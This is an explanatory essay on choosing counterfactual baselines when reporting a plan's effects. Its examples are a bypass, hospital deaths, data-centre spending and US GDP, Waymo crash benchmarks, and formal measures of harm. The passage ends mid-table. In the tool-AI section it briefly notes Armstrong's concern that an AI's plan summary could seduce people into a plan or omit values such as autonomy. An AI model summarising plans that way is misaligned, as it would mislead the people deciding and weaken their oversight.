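# Choosing the counterfactual baseline for describing a plan's effects

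## What does it mean to say that a plan has an effect?

A counterfactual baseline is the course of events against which someone measures a plan's effects. People who draw up public budgets, license roads and dams, run drug trials or assess the risks of new AI models all need one, because "this plan will save lives" and "this plan will cost two billion dollars" mean that more lives will be saved, or more money spent, than in some other case. Writers often leave that other case unstated. Two reports on the same plan can then get every fact right and still disagree about whether it does harm, because their writers compared it with different cases.

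### Plan, outcome, baseline and effect

A plan is a course of action that someone could carry out. Its outcome is the state of the world, or the run of events, that follows if they do. A baseline is the state or course of events that one sets beside that outcome, and the effect is the difference between the two:

effect = outcome(plan) − outcome(baseline)

A counterfactual is what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Many baselines are counterfactuals, but a planner can also compare a plan with the world as it is today, or with a standard such as the average human driver. Nobody can observe a counterfactual. After a town builds a road, an analyst can count the cars in its streets on a given day, but has to estimate how many there would have been that day without the road, using earlier traffic, similar towns or a model. Before the road is built, the analyst has to estimate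 both numbers.

Suppose a town centre carries 12,000 vehicles a day, and the council is considering a bypass. Its engineers forecast that in ten years, with the bypass open, the centre will carry 13,000. Even if it is accurate, this forecast describes an outcome, not an effect, because the figure alone doesn't show whether the bypass increases traffic, reduces it or makes no difference. If the engineers expect 15,000 vehicles a day without the bypass, then the bypass reduces traffic in the centre by 2,000 vehicles a day. Compared with today's count, the same forecast shows an increase of 1,000.

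More detail about the future town would not help. The engineers could add its population, house prices and school enrolment, but the council still could not tell which features of the town were due to the bypass.

### Which differences belong in a report

The formula also doesn't specify which features of the two worlds to compare. A list of every difference between the world with the bypass and the world without it would be endless, and it would not help a councillor decide whether to approve the road. Diggers shift soil and air, and a commuter reaches a junction four seconds late. Because weather is chaotic, such small disturbances grow until, some weeks later, wind and rain follow a different course across much of the planet. In full physical detail, the two worlds soon differ almost everywhere. The same is true of two worlds that at first differ only in whether a surveyor coughs, so a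 list of every difference cannot separate a cough from a burst dam.

Keeping only the differences that somebody could foresee shortens the list considerably. The bypass changes which afternoons in ten years' time will be wet, but it gives no reason to expect more wet afternoons, so the expected rainfall is the same with or without the road. An effect can be foreseeable in total even when the individual cases are not. The owners of a leaking chemical works cannot foresee who will fall ill, for example, but they may well be able to foresee roughly how many people will. Thousands of foreseeable differences remain, such as the tonnes of gravel used, the shade on a particular field and the number of road signs in the county. Somebody has to decide that traffic and money belong in the report and road signs do not, based on a judgement about what matters to its readers.

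This choice of variables is separate from the choice of baseline. Suppose the bypass crosses a meadow, and new houses will cover part of the meadow whether or not the bypass is built.

| | Today | In ten years, with bypass | In ten years, no bypass | Effect against today | Effect against no bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles a day in the centre | 12,000 | 13,000 | 15,000 | +1,000 | −2,000 |
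| Hectares of meadow | 40 | 25 | 30 | −15 | −5 |

Each entry in the last two columns is v(P) − v(B), where v is the variable, P the plan and B the baseline. The analyst has to choose both v and B. If a council reports only vehicles, it leaves out the meadow whichever baseline it uses. If it reports both rows, its readers may still not know whether the road destroys fifteen hectares or five, because that depends on the baseline.

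### A machine that describes plans

Early discussions of AI safety raised the question of what such a report should contain. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute pictured an AGI as a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Karnofsky objected, among other things, that the institute assumed an AGI would be an agent, meaning a system that calculates which action would maximise some parameter P and then carries the action out. He proposed a "tool AI" that would do the same calculation but only summarise the result for a person, who would decide what to do. His analogy was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but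 does not drive the car.

The summary was to cover the recommended action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that would also give high values of P. Much of this is forecast. Karnofsky had sketched the program in a few lines of pseudocode a year earlier, in an email discussion with Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). For each action on a fixed list, a prediction function takes the action and a fixed body of data and returns the expected outcome. A utility function, which the program constructs from the user's request, then scores that outcome. The program reports the highest-scoring action, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

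That loop never subtracts one outcome from another. The user sees a prediction of the world under the winning action, with no marking of the parts that would be there anyway. If the user runs the prediction function again on a different action, the difference between the two outputs is an effect, but the pseudocode doesn't specify which second action to run. The 2012 proposal's list of other high-scoring actions would supply some useful candidates, but they would all be alternative ways of raising P, and doing nothing would often score too low to make the list.

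Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, thought that writing the summary of a plan was nearly the whole problem. A very capable system's best plan would be a series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician and running a certain algorithm, rather than "cure all diseases". A person could judge very little from these steps and would have to rely on the summary. To Armstrong, a good summary is reasonably accurate, does not bury the reader in irrelevant information and does not seduce people into carrying out the plan. Armstrong doubted that designers could write down an objective standard for this. They might forget something, such as human autonomy, which would be a missing row in the bypass table, and the top-ranked plan would then sacrifice it.

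A commenter replied to Armstrong that Karnofsky probably had in mind a less powerful, more transparent system whose inferences people could inspect. That seems a fair reading. Such transparency would help with accuracy, but it would not by itself determine which variables or baseline to use, and people dispute whether AI systems can tell which consequences matter.

The plan's side of the subtraction can also be read in more than one way. In the comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the critique, one reader pointed out that the prediction function could predict either what follows if people carry out the action or what follows if the program outputs the action as its recommendation. These predictions differ whenever advice has consequences of its own. For example, a recommendation to buy up a company's shares may raise their price before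 anyone has acted on it. The reader also wondered whether the function would infer facts about the world from people eventually taking the action. Towns grit their roads on icy days, and icy days have more crashes, so a program that treats gritting as a clue about the weather would forecast more crashes from a plan to grit. For the difference to be an effect of the plan, outcome(plan) has to mean what follows when someone carries the plan out, and the weather that night has to be the same with and without the plan.

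### What data centres added to the US economy

People often report an accounting share in place of an effect. For example, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a period, is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports, so statisticians can calculate how much of a year's growth came from each component. That amount is not necessarily the growth that would have been missing without the component, though it is easy to read it that way.

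Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported a calculation of this sort by the Harvard economist Jason Furman. Information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Excluding those two categories, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. The headline seems to describe an America that never built the data centres, and some commentators treated figures like this as evidence of what was supporting the economy. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, quote a Deutsche Bank newsletter according to which AI machines appeared to be "saving the US economy right now".

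Furman reasoned that without the data centre boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other sectors would have grown more, perhaps enough to make up about half of what the boom contributed. In an interview transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, Furman called the 92% figure the product of "a mechanical accounting exercise" and distinguished it from how the world would have differed without the data centres.

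Part of the gap between the two comes from imports. If an American company had not bought a server from a factory in Mexico, the national accounts would show less investment but also fewer imports, and GDP would hardly change. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtract technology imports and find that the contribution of technology investment to growth in the first quarter of 2025 drops from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. Over the first nine months of the year, the contribution after imports averages about a fifth of growth. In some quarters, subtracting imports removes nearly all of the contribution. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports estimates by Federal Reserve economists that AI spending contributed about 0.75 points in late 2025 before subtracting imports and 0.14 after.

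Even this better share doesn't measure the spending's effect on growth. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* describes the Federal Reserve economists' method as "a mechanical decomposition", which leaves out efficiency gains in other sectors and spending by people whose stocks have risen. Subtracting the data-centre spending also assumes that nothing would have replaced it. Krugman, in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that with unemployment fairly low, the boom is driving up interest rates and crowding out other investment, including housing, offices and factories. In a slump, with idle workers and cheap credit, the same spending would displace much less. The gap between the share and the effect therefore changes with the state of the economy, so no fixed correction can convert one into the other.

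Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the AI boom's effect by comparing two versions of the US economy in FRB/US, the macroeconomic model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting and policy analysis. One version includes the boom. In the other, spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction stays on its 2015–2022 trend. The gap between the two spending paths opens in mid-2024 and reaches 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports. The model's central bank sets interest rates by its default rule, which responds to output and inflation, and those rates affect housing and other sectors that depend on borrowing. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP is about 0.3% higher with the boom than without it, and unemployment is about 0.1 percentage point lower.

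The 0.3% is a difference in the level of GDP after more than two years of extra building, so one cannot compare it directly with a share of a single quarter's growth. The domestic one-fourth of that 1.3% also happens to be about 0.3% of GDP, and Furman attributes the small size of the effect almost entirely to imports. Someone who had only subtracted imports would have come close, but could not have known that without some estimate of the spending's other effects.

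They would also have missed the effect of the stock market, which the accounts don't record as data-centre spending. Share prices rose along with the construction, and people who own shares tend to spend more when they feel richer. Adding the stock-market boom to the simulation raises the effect on GDP to about 0.6% and the fall in unemployment to about 0.3 percentage points. Whether 0.3% or 0.6% is the better answer for GDP depends on whether the "plan" is the construction alone or also includes the share-price gains that came with it.

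The choice of variables also matters. Furman's figures are totals for the whole economy and leave out any productivity gains from AI. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Furman reports this fall but does not attribute it to the boom, which would require an estimate of what the share would have been without the boom.

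Furman warns that this is only one model, and adds that, based on trade data, the import share may be above 75%, which would shrink the effect further. The 0.3% is also only the effect of building data centres faster than the old trend. Total spending on data centres and their equipment is about 2.5% of GDP, and only spending worth 1.3% of GDP is above trend, so close to half of the total appears in both versions of the economy and cancels out. A comparison with an economy that had no data centres would be very different, since banks, hospitals and shops would have to do without computing they already relied on in 2022.

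## Which comparisons can a plan be set against, and what does each leave out?

Furman's 0.3% came from comparing the data-centre boom with an economy that kept building at its old pace. Planners in other fields also have to choose a baseline, and most of the ones they use are of four kinds: the world as it is when the plan starts, what would happen without the plan, the best alternative plan available, and a norm or typical performer.

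Suppose 100 emergency patients from a hospital's district die each year. The district's population is growing and aging, so the managers expect 120 deaths a year in five years if they change nothing. They propose a new system for deciding which patients to treat first, and expect 110 deaths a year with it. They could instead hire more doctors for the night shift, which would bring the number down to 90. Or they could close the emergency department and send patients to a hospital forty minutes away, and would then expect 150.

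| Baseline | Deaths a year in the baseline | Effect of the plan (110 deaths) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 100 | +10 | Will more people die than now? |
| No action | 120 | −10 | Does the plan change how many die? |
| Best alternative (night doctors) | 90 | +20 | Could the hospital do better? |
| Poor alternative (closure) | 150 | −40 | Is the plan better than closing? |

A local newspaper could truthfully report ten more deaths a year while the managers report ten fewer, because they use different baselines. The choice of baseline need not change how the managers rank their options, since 90 deaths are fewer than 110 whatever baseline they subtract from both.

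Naiff and Goel (2023) find shortcomings in all the intuitive definitions of the baseline, which they call a "default world". Their paper, *Low-impact agency*, reviews research on AI systems that change their surroundings as little as possible.

### The present state

The hospital can count deaths this year and again in five years, and nobody has to estimate what would have happened without the plan. This is probably why before-and-after figures are so common. They are also the right figures for some purposes. For example, a manager deciding how many intensive-care beds to buy needs to know how demand will differ from today's, whatever the cause.

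The trouble starts when someone reads the change as the plan's doing. The increase of ten has two parts:

outcome(plan) − today = [outcome(plan) − outcome(no action)] + [outcome(no action) − today]

+10 = −10 + 20

The 20 extra deaths come from the district's growth and ageing. Anyone who reports +10 as the effect of the new system counts those deaths against it and hides the ten lives it saves. When deaths would have fallen anyway, the error favours the plan. If better ambulances were going to cut deaths from 100 to 80, and a bungled reform held them at 90, a before-and-after comparison would show the reform saving ten lives when it had caused ten deaths.

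Today's count also depends partly on chance. If deaths occur independently at an average of 100 a year, a single year's count will typically differ from that average by about ten, as much as the change in question. Hospitals may also be more likely to start reforms after a bad year. If the managers acted after a year with 115 deaths, the next year's count would probably be lower even if the reform did nothing. Averaging several years gives a steadier baseline but does not remove the trend.

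### No action

To separate the plan's effect from the trend, the managers need the figure of 120 deaths a year without the plan, which they can only forecast. Each death they add to that forecast adds one to the number of lives the plan appears to save. If they forecast 130 deaths, the plan appears to save twenty lives a year, and if they forecast 105, it appears to cause five extra deaths.

The people who write this forecast are often the people who want the plan approved. They know the hospital best, and outsiders may not have the data to write a rival forecast. This can skew the forecast even when the managers are honest, because someone who has spent a year working on a problem may believe it is getting worse.

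Some mistakes barely change the estimated saving because they affect both forecasts. Suppose the managers have overestimated the number of patients by 10%. The correct figures would then be about 109 deaths without the plan and 100 with it, so the plan would still save about nine lives rather than ten. A mistake in only one forecast is more serious. If the managers assume that staff will follow the new system perfectly, but that without it staff will do nothing to cope with the extra patients, part of the estimated saving of ten lives comes from those assumptions. Checking whether the two forecasts use the same assumptions can therefore be more useful than checking how accurate either one is.

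A no-action baseline also leaves out everything that the two futures share. "Ten lives saved" omits the 110 deaths that occur under the plan, many of which may be preventable. It also doesn't show that the hospital could have hired night doctors.

### The best alternative

Opportunity cost is the value of the best option that someone gives up by choosing another. If the hospital adopts the new system, it gives up the chance to hire the night doctors, who would prevent 20 deaths each year. The plan still saves ten lives compared with leaving things alone, so a complete description needs both numbers.

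Almost every plan looks harmful against this baseline. If the options all lead to different numbers of deaths, only the one with the fewest can beat its best alternative, because it is the best alternative to all the others. In the example, the new system leads to 20 more deaths than its best alternative, no change to 30 more and closure to 60 more. Only the night doctors show a gain. A reader who hears that the new system leads to 20 more deaths might well conclude that the hospital should change nothing, but then ten more people a year would die than under the new system.

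This baseline requires a forecast for every option, and the option with the best forecast is more likely than the others to have one that is too optimistic, especially if nobody has worked out the details. The managers may have spent months finding out what could go wrong with their own system, while the night doctors have only been suggested in an email.

Comparing a plan with the best alternative also requires a decision about what "best" means. Suppose the night doctors would cost several million pounds a year and closure would save money. The night doctors are then the best alternative for deaths, and closure is the best for the budget. An analyst who compares the plan's deaths with those under the night doctors, and its cost with that of closure, has compared it with a combination that no hospital could carry out. To avoid this, the analyst has to pick one alternative and report all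 of its results, including the bad ones.

### Who writes the list of alternatives

"Better than the best alternative" sounds like a strong claim, but its strength depends on which alternatives somebody has considered.

| Alternatives on the list | Deaths under the best of them | Effect of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | 150 | −40 |
| Closure, no change | 120 | −10 |
| Closure, no change, night doctors | 90 | +20 |

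If the managers have considered only closure, they can truthfully write that their plan saves forty lives a year compared with the best alternative they examined. But closure is such a weak alternative that even doing nothing would save thirty lives a year compared with it.

Adding an alternative to the list can make the plan look worse or leave its effect unchanged, but it cannot make the plan look better, because it cannot raise the lowest number of deaths on the list. If a surgeon suggests a helicopter service that would cut deaths to 70, the plan goes from being 20 deaths worse than the best alternative to being 40 worse, even though the plan itself has not changed.

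It is hard to say where the list should stop, because the right list depends on who is deciding and what they have the power to do. The managers may reasonably leave out the helicopters because they can't pay for them. But the health minister sets the hospital's budget, so for the minister the helicopters are an option.

Comparing a plan with a weak rival is sometimes fair. If the government really will close the department unless the managers reform it, 150 deaths would follow without the plan, so the no-action baseline is 150 instead of 120. Readers then need to know how likely closure is, and the managers have an obvious reason to exaggerate the threat.

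### A reference standard: Waymo and the average driver

A regulator might instead compare the hospital with a typical one. A simple national average would be unfair if this hospital's patients were unusually old, so the regulator would estimate how many deaths a typical hospital would have with the same patients. Suppose the estimate is 125. The hospital would do better than that with the new system, but also with no change at all. The comparison is useful for judging the hospital, but it does not show what the plan achieves.

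Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses this kind of baseline for a well-known safety figure. Its Safety Impact page reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Through June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. Multiplying the difference by the miles driven gives 841 fewer crashes.

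Waymo calculates the 3.77 from police records of injury crashes in the areas where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis use, which excludes freeways, and divides by the miles such vehicles drove there. Taxis go where customers want to go, and dense parts of a city usually have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each area's human crash rate by the miles its own cars drive there. It then raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. It doesn't adjust its own rate this way, because American rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury.

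Waymo also counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. If a Waymo car drives 100 miles and then hits somebody else's car, the company records one crash in 100 miles. Comparing those two rates would make Waymo look twice as dangerous as the human drivers, even though its car crashed as often as each of theirs.

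Waymo cannot adjust its human benchmark for everything that affects crash rates. Crashes are more frequent late at night, for example, but the data on human mileage are annual averages, so the benchmark does not account for the time of day.

These choices affect the result, some of them considerably. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. That would understate the reduction, because Waymo's own count would still include crashes that never reached the police. Crashes in which an airbag deployed are a useful check, because Waymo does not correct the human rate for them, and they also show an 82% reduction.

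The human benchmark also varies far more from city to city than Waymo's injury-crash rate does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco therefore shows the largest reduction, 90%, even though Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile there than in Phoenix, where the reduction is 71%.

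### A second benchmark for the same cars

For *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless-car crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They did this instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. They judged that only 22% of the driverless-car crashes were clearly or possibly serious enough for a call. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes across whole urban areas, without giving extra weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

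Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's own estimate for injury crashes is almost the same, at 82%, but it is based on much higher rates. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's estimate of 3.77, and the rate for Waymo's cars at 0.28, compared with Waymo's estimate of 0.67. Their stricter definition of a crash lowers both rates by a similar proportion, so the percentage hardly changes.

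The two benchmarks disagree more in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for the city's human drivers, about a fifth of Waymo's figure for them, and their rates imply a reduction of 76% instead of 90%. The reduction there in police-reportable crashes of all kinds is only 35%. The benchmarks cover different periods and treat unreported crashes differently, but the weighting by neighbourhood may explain much of the gap. If so, Waymo's benchmark is the better guide to how its cars compare with people driving on the same streets. Either way, the evidence still supports a large reduction in injury crashes, but the exact percentage depends on the method, especially for a single city.

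An overall percentage also leaves out differences between types of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Many of those rear-end crashes are probably other people hitting Waymo's cars. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

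### Would those drivers have driven those miles?

Waymo says it compares its cars with all local drivers to measure its effect on the status quo. That treats a reference standard as a no-action baseline. The two are the same only if average local drivers would have driven the same 271.3 million miles without Waymo. Presumably, some of its passengers would have booked a ride with a human driver, who may be better or worse than average, and others would have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home.

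Professional drivers are a closer comparison for passengers who would otherwise have taken another cab. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers there. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while cars from its rival Cruise crashed considerably more often. Waymo says there is still too little public data on ride-hail drivers to make this comparison across a wide range of crash types.

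Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied. An empty car has no passengers to injure, which partly explains the low injury rate and is arguably a real benefit. But the researchers point out that if robotaxis add to traffic, the benefit to the population could shrink or even reverse. A rate per mile would not show this, because it leaves out the total number of miles driven.

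### The sober, attentive driver

A baseline of all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) called for a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver", arguing that a comparison with drivers at their worst would be too easy to pass. Waymo's current page nonetheless uses all drivers, partly because calculating a crash rate for sober drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive sober. Nobody records that, although police record whether a driver in a crash had been drinking.

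Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, found a way around this with a study that had recorded more than 3,500 American drivers on video. Analysts had classified what drivers were doing in 905 crashes and in 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. Goodall calculated that "model" driving, meaning sober, rested, attentive and cautious, made up about 18.7% of all driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. Dividing one share by the other gives the model driver's crash rate relative to the average:

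0.123 ÷ 0.187 ≈ 0.66

Goodall finds that model drivers have 33% fewer crashes than the average driver, after rounding. Nearly all of that reduction comes from attention. Attentive drivers crashed about as rarely as model drivers, while sober drivers' crash rate was less than 1% below the average. Drivers with a child in the back seat had a lower crash rate than any of these groups, at a third of the average.

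Applying these ratios to Waymo's benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the choice of driver matters:

| Human driver | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Average, from Waymo | 3.77 | 82% |
| Model driver, using Goodall's ratio | 2.5 | 73% |
| With a child in the back seat, using Goodall's ratio | 1.3 | 47% |

The number of crashes avoided falls faster than the percentage, from 841 to about 500 when Waymo is compared with the model driver. Waymo's advantage would disappear only against a driver who crashed 82% less often than average.

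These are illustrations, because Goodall's data include minor bumps that caused no damage, and the ratios for injury crashes may differ. Alcohol, for instance, probably matters much more in severe crashes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues studied fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and noted that police had reported many of the drivers as impaired.

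Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, also doubt that removing one bad habit turns people into model drivers, since drivers who put down their phones tend to find other distractions. That is a good objection to using Goodall's numbers to predict the effect of a phone ban. It seems weaker against using the model driver as a standard, because a standard doesn't have to describe a real driver.

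Their own standard is such a driver, simulated as never impaired and always watching the danger. They placed this driver and Waymo's software in 16 dangerous situations reconstructed from the fatal crashes. The software avoided 12 collisions and the simulated driver avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the driver reduced it by 84%. Sixteen cases is a small sample, and the simulated driver entered each one at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. The test therefore compares only emergency reactions and leaves out whether a careful human would have got into the same situation.

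Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare driverless cars either with how people actually drive or with how well people could drive. They add that beating human drivers does not by itself make a driverless car "safe".

In a survey Goodall describes, most respondents set an even higher standard, wanting an automated car to be safer than at least 95% of drivers. This standard is hard to turn into a crash rate because many people never crash in their lives. The safest few per cent of drivers therefore have no crashes, and a company that had to match them could never have a crash.

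## When does the baseline change which plan looks best, and when only how it is described?

In the hospital example, changing the baseline turned ten lives saved into ten extra deaths, but hiring night doctors remained the best option. Changing the baseline never changes which plan looks best if the planner ranks plans by expected value and subtracts the same fixed baseline from each. It can change which plan looks best if the planner gives losses more weight than gains, as "do no harm" and many other ethical rules require.

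### When the baseline cancels

Let v(P) be the value of the outcome under plan P and b the value of the baseline. E stands for expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The planner scores each plan by its expected effect:

score(P) = E[v(P)] − E[b]

For any two plans P and Q,

score(P) − score(Q) = (E[v(P)] − E[b]) − (E[v(Q)] − E[b]) = E[v(P)] − E[v(Q)]

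The baseline b cancels when we subtract Q's score from P's, so P leads Q by the same amount whatever b is. A higher baseline lowers every score equally, which can turn every reported gain into a loss but cannot change the ranking. An error in forecasting the baseline doesn't change the ranking either.

The proof requires the same baseline for every plan. Suppose one department compares the new system (110 deaths) with the 120 deaths expected if nothing changes, while another compares the night doctors (90 deaths) with this year's 100. Each plan then appears to save ten lives, although 20 fewer people would die with the night doctors. The best-alternative baseline also differs between plans, but it happens to preserve their order, because only the best plan does better than its baseline and all the others are compared with the best plan.

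The baseline can still change a decision if the decision rule depends on the sign of the effect. Managers who approve any plan that "saves lives" will approve the new system if the baseline is 120 deaths and reject it if the baseline is 100. When there is only one plan to consider, this rule amounts to choosing between the plan and the baseline, so the baseline should be whatever will happen if the managers reject the plan.

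Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove a more general version for losses that depend on what would have happened under the options the decision-maker turned down. Any part of the loss that is the same for every option does not affect the ranking. If the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each option, and there are only two options, there is always an ordinary loss, based only on the chosen option's outcome, that gives the same ranking.

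With three or more options, such an ordinary loss may not exist. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release an arrestee, order supervision or detain them until trial. Suppose the judge assigns an extra loss to detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. The case for detention over release then depends partly on how well supervision would have worked, and no ordinary loss can reproduce that dependence.

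### Rules that give losses extra weight

Suppose two plans affect two people, Ann and Bill. Plan P would leave Ann with a well-being of 6 and Bill with 2, and plan Q would leave Ann with 3 and Bill with 6. Today Ann has 5 and Bill has 2. If nobody does anything, Ann will end up with 3 and Bill with 5.

| Baseline (Ann, Bill) | Effect of P = (6, 2) | Effect of Q = (3, 6) | Who loses? |
|---|---|---|---|
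| Today (5, 2) | (+1, 0), total +1 | (−2, +4), total +2 | Ann, under Q |
| No action (3, 5) | (+3, −3), total 0 | (0, +1), total +1 | Bill, under P |

Q's total is one point higher than P's against either baseline. But a planner who refuses to make anyone worse off must choose P when comparing with today and Q when comparing with no action. A planner who minimises the number of people made worse off will make the same switch.

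A milder rule allows harm but penalises it. Any effect is a gain minus a loss:

v − b = max(0, v − b) − max(0, b − v)

If gains and losses have equal weight, the two terms recombine and b cancels as before. If each unit of loss carries an additional penalty λ, the remaining term, −λ·max(0, b − v), still depends on b. Measured against today, P scores 8 and Q scores 9 − 2λ, so P ranks first when λ is above one half. Measured against no action, P scores 8 − 3λ and Q scores 9, so Q always ranks first. The baseline therefore changes which plan ranks first only if the planner sets λ above one half.

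Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a penalty of this kind to software that learns by trial and error to choose treatments. In their example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but each round leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and cuts the average harm rate from a half to a quarter. These rates use medication as the reference action, and Li and colleagues suggest ordering the options beforehand by severity or cost. If surgery were the reference, medication would count as harming every patient who would have done better with surgery.

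Risk aversion can also make the choice of plan depend on the baseline, even when only one total is at stake. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the world will be worth 0 or 10 if a donor does nothing. Project A adds 1 either way, leaving the world at 1 or 11. Project B brings the world to 12 if it would have been at 0, and to 2 if it would have been at 10. B's outcome is clearly better, since it gives an even chance of 2 or 12 instead of 1 or 11. But compared with doing nothing, A makes a certain difference of +1, while B makes a difference of either +12 or −8. A donor who dislikes risk in that difference may therefore choose A.

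Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that such choices conflict with real benevolence because they violate stochastic dominance. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. *Better difference-making views* proposes versions of the difference-making view that avoid this problem, for instance by treating gains and losses more symmetrically or by no longer privileging inaction as the default.

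### The counterfactual account of harm

Many philosophers and lawyers define harm using a baseline. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, if nobody had performed it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula that an AI system could use when making decisions. It requires a default action, which serves as the baseline, and a causal model of what would happen to the same person under either action. If U is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are, then

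expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]

Expected benefit has the same formula as expected harm, with the two utilities swapped. Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default, so a system that maximises expected utility will accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. To make it more cautious, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility.

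The paper illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%.

| | Survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed, but would have recovered untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

If only survival counts, both treatments have the same expected utility. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived, and any positive λ gives the same preference. A clinical trial would show 80% survival with either drug and 50% without, which is compatible with a harm rate anywhere from 0 to 20%. Researchers would have to know how the drugs work to tell them apart.

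The preference also depends on the default action. If treatment 2 is standard care, treatment 1 harms the patients who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2. If the treatments work independently, that is 80% of the 20% who die, or 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 harms nobody because it is the default, and the same penalty now favours it.

Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, which they think depends on what someone wants to know. If a doctor neglects to give the treatment that guidelines require and the patient dies, the default would be the required treatment, so the doctor has done harm. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing and the patient dies, the default would be no treatment, so the passer-by has failed to help but has not harmed anyone. To judge how dangerous a drug is in itself, Richens and colleagues would compare it with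 no treatment, even if guidelines recommend the drug.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. An outcome below that level can be a harm if the action caused it. This replaces the counterfactual baseline with a reference standard, which someone still has to set. Richens and colleagues object to treating only low levels of well-being as harm, because a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's money harms the winner even if the winner is still rich.

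Their own measure can make a practical difference when small benefits come with large harms. They applied it to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, with a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a heavy penalty on harm (λ = 100), the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. According to the model, a lower dose could remove 90% of the harm while reducing the average effect by only 2%. The trials did not observe the same patient's outcome at two doses under identical conditions, so the estimate of harm depends on the model's assumptions about how those outcomes are related.

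### Three treatments for tuberculosis

When there are more than two options, comparing them in pairs can produce a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, demonstrate this with an invented example about patients with latent tuberculosis (TB), an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from worst to best and number them 1 to 6:

| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
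|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2. TB resistant to strong antibiotics | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3. TB resistant to weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent TB | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5. Cure with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6. Cure without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |
| Average outcome number | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

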